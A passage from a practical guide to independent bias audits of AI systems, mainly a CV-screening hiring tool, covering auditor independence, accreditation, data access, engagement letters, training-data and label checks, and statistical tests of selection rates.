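The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose an outside consultancy uses a language model to judge whether the CV tool describes men and women equally warmly, and the tool used the same model to write the descriptions. The consultancy gets 2 for party and 0 for substrate, so the review gets 0. Having a person read the descriptions instead would raise the substrate grade for that check to 3, because a person shares no components with the tool.

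Adding more AI judges has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same things. If the correlation between any two judges' misses is *ρ*, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

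The protocol has seven steps:

1. List the systems and tools involved, including the auditor's.
2. Map who pays, hosts and can instruct each party.
3. Trace the components that the two sides share. If either side withholds this information, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.
4. Grade every record on which the opinion will rest.
5. Probe how the system behaves.
6. Have a named person, never an AI system, decide on the opinion.
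7. Publish the opinion with all three grades.

In the fourth step, the auditor also notes whether each record is complete, which population it came from and what it leaves out. In hiring, these notes may matter more than the grades. A tamper-proof list of everyone the CV tool scored is excellent evidence about those applicants, but it omits everyone the form rejected.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different arrangements would expose a fault. In their model, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different technology and better records catches and reports 51.6%. These percentages depend on assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and nobody has measured them in real audits. The protocol is also meant for AI agents that act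 with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think an ordinary audit is enough for a classifier that scores applications for a human to decide. Many of the errors in a bias review come from the choice of groups, measures and rows, and using a different model won't fix those. A buyer of the CV tool can therefore use the three questions and ignore the percentages.

Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that Local Law 144's definition of an independent auditor covers only whether the auditor is a third party. The January 2026 proposals by Brundage and colleagues also focus mainly on the auditor's separation from the company, and would strengthen it in three ways. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would require the same access and reporting rights for every auditor, so a company would gain little by shopping around for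 an accommodating one. People moving between auditors and audited companies would have to observe a cooling-off period.

The proposals concern safety and security at leading AI developers, but vendors of hiring tools have the same incentives. The main difficulty is a shortage of experts, which long cooling-off periods would worsen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. They do not recommend a particular way of paying auditors. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay them, but there is little evidence yet on how well such schemes work.

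### What accreditation covers

A bidder may offer a certificate as proof of competence. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks it uses to run its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). National accreditation bodies assess these certifiers.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the rules. Certifiers may not sell their clients consulting on AI management, data protection, information security or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". If a certifier has done either for a client, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client.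 Audit teams need to know about AI and the field in which the client uses it. A buyer can copy these rules into a contract even if the reviewer is not accredited.

The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, has finished a trial of accreditation for these certifiers and is taking applications, as UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* reports. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first certifier it accredited. In August 2026 the training and certification company PECB (2026) announced the first UKAS accreditation for certifying individual auditors of AI management systems. These accreditations all concern management systems, so a vendor could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its CV tool has an impact ratio of 0.5, and a certified lead auditor may never have calculated an impact ratio.

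The UK government also wants to turn AI assurance into a profession. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. The government puts individuals first and warns that certifying processes now could suggest a consensus on methods that doesn't exist and make it harder to update them. The roadmap mentions ISO/IEC 24027, a standard on assessing bias that BSI already uses in its testing service, as a possible basis for future certification.

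The government has since convened a consortium for an initial year, as described in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. Their task is to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information reviewers need. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that all three were still under way in September 2026 and that the field had no professional body to uphold standards. The laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which may eventually make different reviewers' results easier to compare.

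For now, a buyer has to judge competence directly. NTIA suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, and warns that strict credentials could leave too few auditors. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask how a bidder handles small samples and whether it tests groups beyond those listed in local law. A buyer would learn more from a short exercise than from either answer. The buyer could give each bidder the same invented hiring records, in which two jobs have opposite gaps between groups that cancel out in the total, and see who notices.

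### What each level of access allows

A skilled reviewer can still reach only the conclusions that the available material supports.

| Access | What the reviewer can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a name or a career break changes the score | How many real applicants this affects, and why it happens |
| Operating records | How often the system selected real people from each group | What caused a gap, and what happened to people missing from the records |
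| Model and training data | Which examples, labels or variables may produce a gap | How recruiters use the score |
| Staff and documents | Who chose the data and the pass mark, and their stated reasons | Whether the system behaves as they describe |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query a system and see its answers. The auditor chooses the inputs, so there is little doubt that the system produced the result. The method works before the system is deployed, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal the system's design. But it can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

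For a hiring tool already in use, query access alone is a weak minimum. Suppose the reviewer sends the CV tool 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a man's or woman's name, and the scores match. The tool might still reject far more women if it penalises career breaks, which this test would miss because both CVs in each pair have the same work history. The reviewer would see that gap in the operating records, but not its cause. The reviewer could then vary the career breaks in a new set of queries, and look in the training data for people with breaks whom past recruiters had rejected. Interviews might establish whether anyone at the vendor had noticed.

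Query results also apply only to the version and settings that the reviewer tested. A vendor that provides a test account should confirm that the account matches the employer's, and the reviewer can check by running some past applications through it and comparing the scores.

Getting this material is often the hardest part. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data access as a frequent obstacle for auditors. New York's law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* called vendors one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked their access to data they needed. Some clients released full data only after the first results suggested a problem.

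Vendors' secrets and applicants' privacy both need protection. The UK government points to secure environments, where a reviewer can run tests without taking the model or data away. The reviewer must also be able to check that the records are complete. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions. At the least, the report should state what the vendor refused to provide and which conclusions the reviewer couldn't reach as a result.

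### Should the vendor pay?

Vendors pay for many of these reviews and cooperate with them, which has advantages. A vendor that wants the review can open its training data, quickly explain an odd variable and connect the reviewer with engineers who can fix problems. One review can also serve hundreds of employers that couldn't each afford their own. An auditor in *Auditing Work* compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial ("we must have given you the wrong data") and ending in acceptance. An outsider who publishes and moves on may never get a company to accept the findings.

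Outsiders have prompted repairs, though. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru independently tested commercial facial recognition on a diverse set of faces and found severe gaps in accuracy. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that IBM then released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms. Twitter opened its image-cropping algorithm to a public contest for finding bias. Outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the algorithm favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most previews. Anyone with suitable photographs could test those systems, but an outsider can't easily send applications through a hiring tool that runs inside an employer's software, and has no way to see the real selection rates.

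The main argument against having the vendor pay is that the vendor picks the reviewer. If five firms bid and one has a reputation for gentle reports, that firm may win without anyone asking it to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even if a reviewer's reputation is its main asset, fear of losing it deters bad work only if somebody can detect that work, and nobody can when both the report and the data are confidential.

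The other danger is a narrow scope, which a vendor can do more to address. It can publish the contract and the test plan before testing begins, let customers choose which groups and jobs to test, and give up any veto over the results. These steps would make a vendor-paid review worth reading, although the reviewer would still hope to be hired again. Researchers have studied one hiring vendor, pymetrics, under two contrasting arrangements.

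A company that hasn't yet bought the CV tool would do better to choose and pay the reviewer itself and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of the sale, because it wants to know about faults before it signs. Once it has used the tool for two years, its interests are closer to the vendor's, since a bad result could help rejected applicants sue. It could then let staff representatives or an insurer help choose the reviewer.

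### What the engagement letter should fix

Most of these problems are easier to settle before the work starts than after a bad result. The letter between the company and its reviewer should attach the signed plan and cover at least the following:

- The exact product, version and settings under review, and the dates of the records.
- The access that the vendor will give, with deadlines, and what the reviewer will report if the access doesn't arrive.
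- A fee that doesn't depend on the findings, with payment due even if the client ends the review early.
- A list of everything else the reviewer has sold to the company or vendor in the past two years, and a ban on selling them repairs for an agreed period afterwards.
- The reviewer's right to add checks, and a budget for them.
- Who may see applicants' data, where it stays, when the reviewer deletes it and what happens after a breach.
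- A promise that the vendor won't train or tune the tool on the test inputs.
- A fixed period, perhaps two weeks, for the company and vendor to correct factual errors, with unresolved objections printed in the report.
- Who may publish what, including a summary that the client can't edit. If a lawyer commissions the work, the letter should also settle whether the company will claim legal privilege, because that could keep the findings from the public.
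- The named person who signs the opinion, and the reviewer's liability and insurance if the work is negligent.
- The changes that end the report's validity, such as a new model, a different pass mark or use for another kind of job.

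## Reviewing the data a system takes in

Once the engagement letter is signed, the reviewer can ask for the data. The review has six steps, and the findings from each suggest where to look when testing the outputs.

| Step | Test | Evidence to request | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the sources | Trace a random sample of records to their origin | Inventory, contracts, collection dates, data dictionary | The vendor leaves out data and models it took over from others |
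| Compare the people | Divide each group's share of the data by its share of the people served | Counts by group and outcome together | A percentage hides a tiny count |
| Check the labels | Compare each label with an independent measure, group by group | Labelling instructions, labellers' agreement rates by group | The label records how people were treated, not what they needed or could do |
| Look for proxies | Try to predict each person's group from the other variables | Full list of variables, with group data kept separately | The vendor deletes the column for sex and stops there |
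| Check the cleaning | Count each group before and after every step | Raw data, scripts, logs of exclusions | The vendor kept only the cleaned version |
| Examine what the system reads in use | Inspect the exact inputs behind a sample of outputs | Logs, instructions, connected folders | Somebody connects a new source after the review |

### Where the data came from

The CV tool's vendor might list its data sources as old applications from twelve client firms, ratings by paid contractors and a bought set of job descriptions. It might forget another company's language model, which writes the summaries, or labels left over from an earlier version of the tool. For each source, the reviewer needs to know who collected the data, when, from whom and for what purpose.

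*Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote as an outside expert for the European Data Protection Board, suggests asking whether the developer documented the origin of its sources and justified choosing them. This documentation can be wrong, so the reviewer should also pick perhaps 50 records at random and ask the vendor to trace each one. If the vendor can't trace eight of them, probably between 8% and 29% of the whole set has no known origin.

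### Whom the data describe

Suppose a clinic is considering a tool that checks photographs for skin cancer. Dark-skinned patients make up 4% of the vendor's images and 18% of the clinic's patients, so their representation ratio is 4/18, or about 0.22. A ratio of 1 would mean the shares match. No official standard, including Article 10 of the EU AI Act, sets a passing ratio, and the four-fifths rule doesn't apply here because it concerns selection rates.

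The reviewer needs counts as well as percentages. If 4% of a set of 10,000 images show dark skin, that is 400 images. If 5% of those show cancer, the vendor has only 20 examples of cancer on dark skin. A set of a million images with the same proportions would have 2,000, which might be plenty.

A shortage of cases also weakens the test that is supposed to reveal the problem. Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that the tool detects. If it detects 80% of 200 cancers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. With 20 cancers the margin is about 17.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 62% and 98%. (The formula is rough for samples this small. Wilson's method, which handles them better, gives 58% to 92%.)

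Suppose the tool detects 90% of 480 cancers on lighter skin. The gap of ten points could easily be chance, and the vendor could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference. But the same results are compatible with a gap of 27 points. To reduce the margin of error for dark skin to 5.5 points, the vendor would need 200 cancers, which means about 4,000 images of dark skin. If it kept collecting images in the same proportions, it would need 100,000 in total. Working with clinics that treat more dark-skinned patients would be much cheaper.

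The right comparison group is less obvious for a hiring tool. Past applicants are a poor benchmark if the job adverts put some people off, and the national population includes children and pensioners. Reviewers of a hiring system in Barcelona used the labour force. For a job that requires a licence, licence holders may be a better choice. When two sensible benchmarks give different answers, the reviewer should report both.

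A low ratio is a reason to test the outputs carefully, but it doesn't prove that the tool harms anyone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that representative data is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, partly because developers can give extra weight to examples from a small group. Weighting has limits, though, because counting the same 20 cancers ten times adds no information about what other cancers look like.

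### Whether labels mean the same for each group

The CV tool's vendor treats the label "hired" as a sign that the candidate was good. If past recruiters were harder on women, the label means something different for women than for men.

To check whether the "hired" label is biased, the reviewer needs a separate judgment of the candidates that doesn't depend on it. Experienced recruiters could rate a random sample of the old CVs, with names and other signs of sex removed. Suppose past recruiters had hired 40% of the men these raters consider strong, and 28% of the women they consider strong. A tool that predicts "hired" perfectly would repeat the gap. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because a woman whom an earlier employer refused to promote will have a thinner CV, and blind raters will mark her down for it.

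If people labelled the data specially for training, the reviewer should ask how often two labellers agreed, broken down by group. The overall rate can look healthy even when agreement is low for one group. For example, if two labellers agree on 95% of 900 CVs from native speakers but only 65% of 100 CVs from other applicants, they agree on 92% overall.

Other recorded values can have the same fault. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes how doctors in the United Kingdom used to adjust estimates of kidney function for ethnicity. The adjustment could change the estimates for Black patients, and so affect who was referred to a specialist or considered for a transplant. A model trained on those records takes in the adjustment along with the blood results.

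### The algorithm that used cost to measure need

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that helped hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

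The researchers had unusually good access to data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what it was trained to predict, and the patients' medical records. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

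At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Yet the algorithm did well at its stated job of predicting costs. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same later costs. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

Both findings could be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underrate how ill Black patients were. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients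 just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows whom each model put in its top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
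|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group and reduced that group's share of the hospital's spending. The drop in spending share matters much more if the programme exists to save money than if it exists to treat illness, so the hospital has to decide the programme's purpose before anyone can call a label wrong.

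Human judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The researchers took the results to the vendor, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

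A reviewer who had checked the scores only against the label would have passed this product. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the similar point that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and the health system should have run a "proxy audit" before deployment, under independent supervision. They would have asked what the predicted quantity measures, and for whom, and then compared groups using claims linked to clinical records. This comparison requires the deployer's help, because a vendor may hold only the claims while the hospital has the blood tests.

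### Later work on the same problem

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a test that uses much less data to look for bad labels. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's records, and uses the learning curve to estimate how many records the network needs. If the network needs very different numbers of records for Black and white patients with the same label, the label may be applied to different kinds of people in each group.

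The researchers tried the method on 1,024 health records, 3% of those available. Among patients labeled high-risk based on total cost, the two groups' values differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to one group needing about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When they used chronic conditions as the label, they found no significant difference. The method can also suggest whether to collect more data from one group or change the label.

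AEquity is promising as a first check that takes few resources. But Gulamali and colleagues already knew that cost was the faulty label, and a difference between groups might have a medical explanation rather than reflect bias. A reviewer would still need clinical records to determine the cause.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that programmes for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically still rank patients by predicted cost or hospital use. They compared clinics that ranked high-risk patients by predicted emergency and hospital visits with clinics that switched to ranking them by how likely the support was to help. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months, with similar effects across racial groups. The size of the effect is uncertain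 because the study did not assign clinics at random and several of the researchers work for the company that provided the care. Using visits as a label also misses ill people who never get to a hospital.

### Looking for proxies

The health-care vendor had left out race, but the label still introduced bias. Inputs that act as proxies for a trait such as race or sex can also introduce it. To check the CV tool for proxies, the reviewer can train a simple model to predict each applicant's sex from the tool's other inputs. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right half the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, the inputs together contain a lot of information about sex, even if no single variable reveals it.

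The reviewer next finds which variables reveal an applicant's sex and whether the tool uses them. Nearly every variable correlates with something, so the reviewer shouldn't demand that the vendor remove every proxy. More men than women hold forklift licences, but a warehouse may need forklift drivers. It has no similar reason to consider whether an applicant attended a women's college. For each suspicious variable, the reviewer can check whether it predicts good work among women and among men separately, and how much accuracy the tool loses without it.

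Some proxies are hard to guess in advance. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke prediction model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These had little to do with strokes but identified people who used a lot of health care, so the model could perform differently for people who seldom saw a doctor. A clinician would probably have questioned sinusitis as a predictor, which is a good reason to have clinicians review such lists.

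This test requires information that the vendor may have deleted. Deleting records of people's sex, for example, makes a product harder to test for bias, even if the vendor did it for the sake of fairness. One item on Galdon Clavell's checklist is whether the developer has separated and de-identified data that isn't needed for training but will be needed for later checks.

### What cleaning and filtering removed

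Developers discard a lot of data before training, usually for sensible reasons such as duplicates or missing fields. Suppose the CV tool's vendor started with 5,000 men and 5,000 women and dropped every CV with an unexplained gap of more than a year. This removed 4% of the men and 14% of the women, leaving 4,800 and 4,300. The final set is still 47% female, which looks fine, but it contains no examples of women with such gaps succeeding.

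The reviewer should count each group's records before and after every cleaning step, and then read a sample of the rejected records. If the vendor won't share the records, it can run the count while the reviewer watches. If the vendor has deleted the raw data, the reviewer can at least run the cleaning script on the deployer's own applications and see whose it removes.

Filling in missing values can do as much damage as deleting records. A vendor might replace a missing salary with the average, which would overstate the salaries of people in low-paid work who preferred not to answer. Galdon Clavell suggests checking that the developer documented any such method. The reviewer can also compare how many values the vendor filled in for each group.

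### Documents and records the system reads in use

A hiring tool may read the job description, the CV, a recruiter's notes and a folder of company documents for every decision. The employer chooses most of these inputs, so a review of the vendor's training data would miss them.

If an employer asks the CV tool to compare applicants with the profiles of its 20 best performers, and 18 of them are men, the tool will use a mostly male benchmark every time it runs, even if the vendor balanced the training data perfectly. The reviewer should take a random sample of real decisions and examine the exact input for each, including the hidden instructions. They should also check how accurately the software extracted the text. If it misreads foreign date formats, it may create false career gaps for people who trained abroad.

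A reviewer checking for slant has to separate what is in the library from what the system retrieves from it. A chat system that answers questions about tax policy might have access to 50 articles from each side of a dispute but retrieve 40 from one side and 10 from the other. Adding articles won't fix that, because the fault is in the search. If the library itself held 80 articles from one side and 20 from the other, the employer would need to look at who chose the articles.

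These sources can change at any time. The reviewer should record the date and version of each one, and the deployer should keep a log of later additions.

### What changes with general-purpose models

A vendor that built its CV tool on another company's language model can show reviewers its own fine-tuning data and instructions, but it has probably never seen the text used to train the underlying model. That text may run to trillions of words, mostly from the web. Reviewers also can't check who is represented in it the way they could compare a list of people in a medical dataset with a clinic's patients, because a web page may be written by one group about another, and nobody recorded either group.

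Outsiders can examine collections that developers publish. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a public collection of English web pages that Google researchers had filtered from a larger crawl. One filter dropped any page containing a word on a list of banned words. It was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some pages that were neither sexual nor offensive. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

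The researchers could measure this because they could compare the collection with and without the filter. The percentages are approximate because dialect-classification software makes mistakes, but the gap is too wide for those mistakes alone to explain. The result applies to one filter on one collection. Other developers may filter differently, and an outsider usually can't tell. A buyer with enough bargaining power could write a few hundred harmless passages about different groups, or in different dialects, and ask the developer to report how many its filters would reject, which wouldn't require revealing the training data.

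### What the disclosure laws let a reviewer see

The European Union and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU AI Act's requirement applies to general-purpose models. In its July 2025 template for the summary, the European Commission asks for, among other things, the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of the law's main requirement, a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve listed topics. These topics include the data's sources, the use of synthetic data, and whether the developer cleaned or processed the data.

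Shen and colleagues sort access to data into levels and ask what each would allow somebody to check. Applied to a bias review, their levels look roughly like this:

| What the reviewer gets | What it can show | Do these summaries provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of sources and processing | Which kinds of source the developer says it used | Yes |
| Answers to whether a particular document is in the data | Whether a community's newspaper or forum is included | No |
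| A large random sample | The mix of languages, dialects, topics and viewpoints | No |
| All the data | The same for very small groups, and the effect of filters if the rejected text is included | No |

A summary can still help a reviewer decide what to test. If it lists no sources from Africa, for example, a buyer that hires in Nairobi has good reason to test the model on Kenyan CVs. But the reviewer can't calculate a representation ratio from the summary.

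The summaries are also hard to verify. With some effort, a reviewer may be able to confirm that a model trained on a source the developer named, but showing that the developer left nothing out is much harder. In a copyright case against Meta, the company named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs had lawyers to challenge that list, but nobody has the same incentive to check a summary on a company's website.

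Enforcement is weaker in California than in the EU, where the Commission can fine developers from August 2026. Shen and colleagues note that California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format, and that penalties under the state's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation.

The Californian law may not survive in its present form. The AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A district court refused to suspend the law, which took effect in January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Because xAI sued over a requirement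 to disclose high-level summaries, reviewers shouldn't expect developers to volunteer a random sample of their data.

### Datasheets and data-quality standards

A vendor may offer a datasheet instead of the data itself. A datasheet is a questionnaire in which the makers of a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is unsuitable for. A good one saves the reviewer days of work and may list gaps that a sales brochure would omit. But the information is self-reported, and Kim and colleagues list datasheets among the tools that have proved difficult to put into practice.

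ISO/IEC 5259, a series of standards on data quality for machine learning, defines measures such as completeness, balance and representativeness, so that two vendors who report them should mean the same thing. Each organisation sets its own targets, so a vendor could follow the standard carefully and still decide that it was enough for 4% of its images to show dark skin.

For a bias review, a datasheet is usually more useful than a claim to follow the standard, because the datasheet describes the actual data, while the claim mostly shows that the vendor has a process for measuring quality. The reviewer should treat both as claims to check. Picking five factual statements from the datasheet and asking for the records behind them takes an afternoon, and if two are wrong, the reviewer should put little trust in the rest of the document.

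### When output tests have to stand in

Sometimes the reviewer can't get the data because the developer of the underlying language model won't share it, or because the vendor has deleted it or refuses to provide it. The reviewer must then rely on output tests, which is already normal for most tools built on closed general-purpose models. Even then, the reviewer can usually examine the fine-tuning data and the data the tool takes in during use. The vendor's lack of access to the base model's data shouldn't excuse it from showing its own.

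Without the data, reviewers often can't tell what caused a gap. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that researchers without an algorithm's training data, objective and method "can only guess" at the mechanism. A vendor that guesses wrong may spend months fixing the wrong thing.

The reviewer also loses the easiest way to notice who is missing from the data, such as applicants with a long illness. A good score may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewer can't rule out that the model saw the test material during training. Newly written test cases reduce that risk.

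The most serious problem for a reviewer who can't see the training data is that they can't check its labels. If they judge the outputs against the same kind of label that trained the system, the outputs and labels will share an error and the results will look fair, as they did when the health-care algorithm predicted cost. The reviewer should therefore spend part of the budget on an independent measure of what the system is supposed to find, such as a skills test for applicants or a clinical examination for patients.

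## Testing scores and decisions from operating records

Operating records show what the CV tool did to real applicants. The reviewer needs a row for each application, with the date, the job, the version of the tool, the score, the decision at each step and the applicant's group, if anyone recorded it.

The records usually need cleaning first. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored. They first removed models that had never assessed a real applicant, applications without a score, and duplicates. Repeat applications can also distort the tests, because the usual statistical methods treat each application as separate evidence. Pymetrics scores people on how they play a set of online games and reuses the results for 330 days, so someone who applies for five jobs in that time gets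 five related scores. If many people applied more than once, the reviewer should check that the result holds with one application per person.

### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose the tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 88 of 400 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the impact ratio is 0.73. A two-sample z-test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

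*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for both groups together, which is 388/1,400, or 0.277. The standard error in the denominator is 0.0265, so *z* is 0.08/0.0265, or about 3.0.

If the underlying rates were equal, *z* would be beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time, and beyond 3.0 about 1 time in 400. These probabilities are p-values. Bommasani and colleagues counted a gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96.

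Under the Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The practical condition matters for very large employers. If a tool selects 15,000 of 50,000 men and 14,600 of 50,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.97, but *z* is about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selecting women at the men's rate would have added 400 women. Whether a shortfall of 400 is large is a judgement, so the reviewer should report the number of people along with the ratio.

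### Small samples

A smaller employer might have selected 30 of 100 men and 9 of 40 women. The impact ratio is 0.75, so the four-fifths rule flags the difference. But *z* is 0.9, and a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 37 times in 100.

These counts don't show that the tool is fair, because they are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.39 to 1.43. If the true rates were 30% and 22%, as in the larger sample, a test on 100 men and 40 women would fail to detect the gap about 85% of the time. With five times as many applicants and the same observed rates as in the small sample, *z* would reach 2.0.

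A reviewer needs about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%, a ratio of 0.8. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job. They can add data from earlier years if the tool hasn't changed, or group similar jobs under a plan made in advance. If the sample is still small, the reviewer should report the range of plausible ratios and describe the result as inconclusive, because otherwise a vendor could appear to pass just by testing very few people.

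Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, a minimum they take from EEOC guidance. That avoids the most erratic ratios, but a test on 30 people still has little statistical power. The z-test becomes unreliable when the tool selected or rejected only a handful of people from a group. In that case the reviewer should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value directly from the possible counts.

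### Many groups and jobs at once

Samples are even smaller for combined groups, such as Hispanic women. If each combined group has 71 people, as in the earlier example, and half of the top group is selected, another group's selection rate has to fall to about one in three people before *z* reaches 1.96.

A small group can also distort the results for every other group, because the impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Suppose the tool selects seven of the ten people in one group and half of every other group. The other groups then all have an impact ratio of 0.71, although a group of ten with a 50% chance of selection would have seven or more people selected about one time in six. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found that New York's auditors differed over which groups could serve as the reference group. The plan should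 set a minimum size for the reference group.

Running many tests also produces false alarms, as the earlier example of 20 comparisons showed. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits them. The reviewer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The reviewer then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and every one above it in the list. Suppose ten groups of jobs produce six p-values below 0.05:

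| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

The third result is slightly over its own limit, but the reviewer still flags it because the fourth is within its limit. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the results flagged this way will be false alarms.

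In the pymetrics records, the correction cut the share of positions with adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%, and against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

A correction can also hide real gaps, particularly in small jobs. Bommasani and colleagues used the corrected figures for their main results but noted that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can investigate a single employer. A rejected applicant's lawyer will also look at one job rather than all 1,746. The reviewer should report both sets of figures and treat a gap that appears only in the uncorrected results as a reason to collect more data.

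### Using the employer's real cut-off

The reviewer should find out which cut-offs the employer uses, because a comparison at the median can miss a gap among the top scorers. At pymetrics, a score of 0.5 separated "recommend" from "do not recommend", but some clients added a "highly recommend" tier and others divided applicants into five bands. A ratio calculated at 0.5 is not much use if a recruiter calls only the people in the top band.

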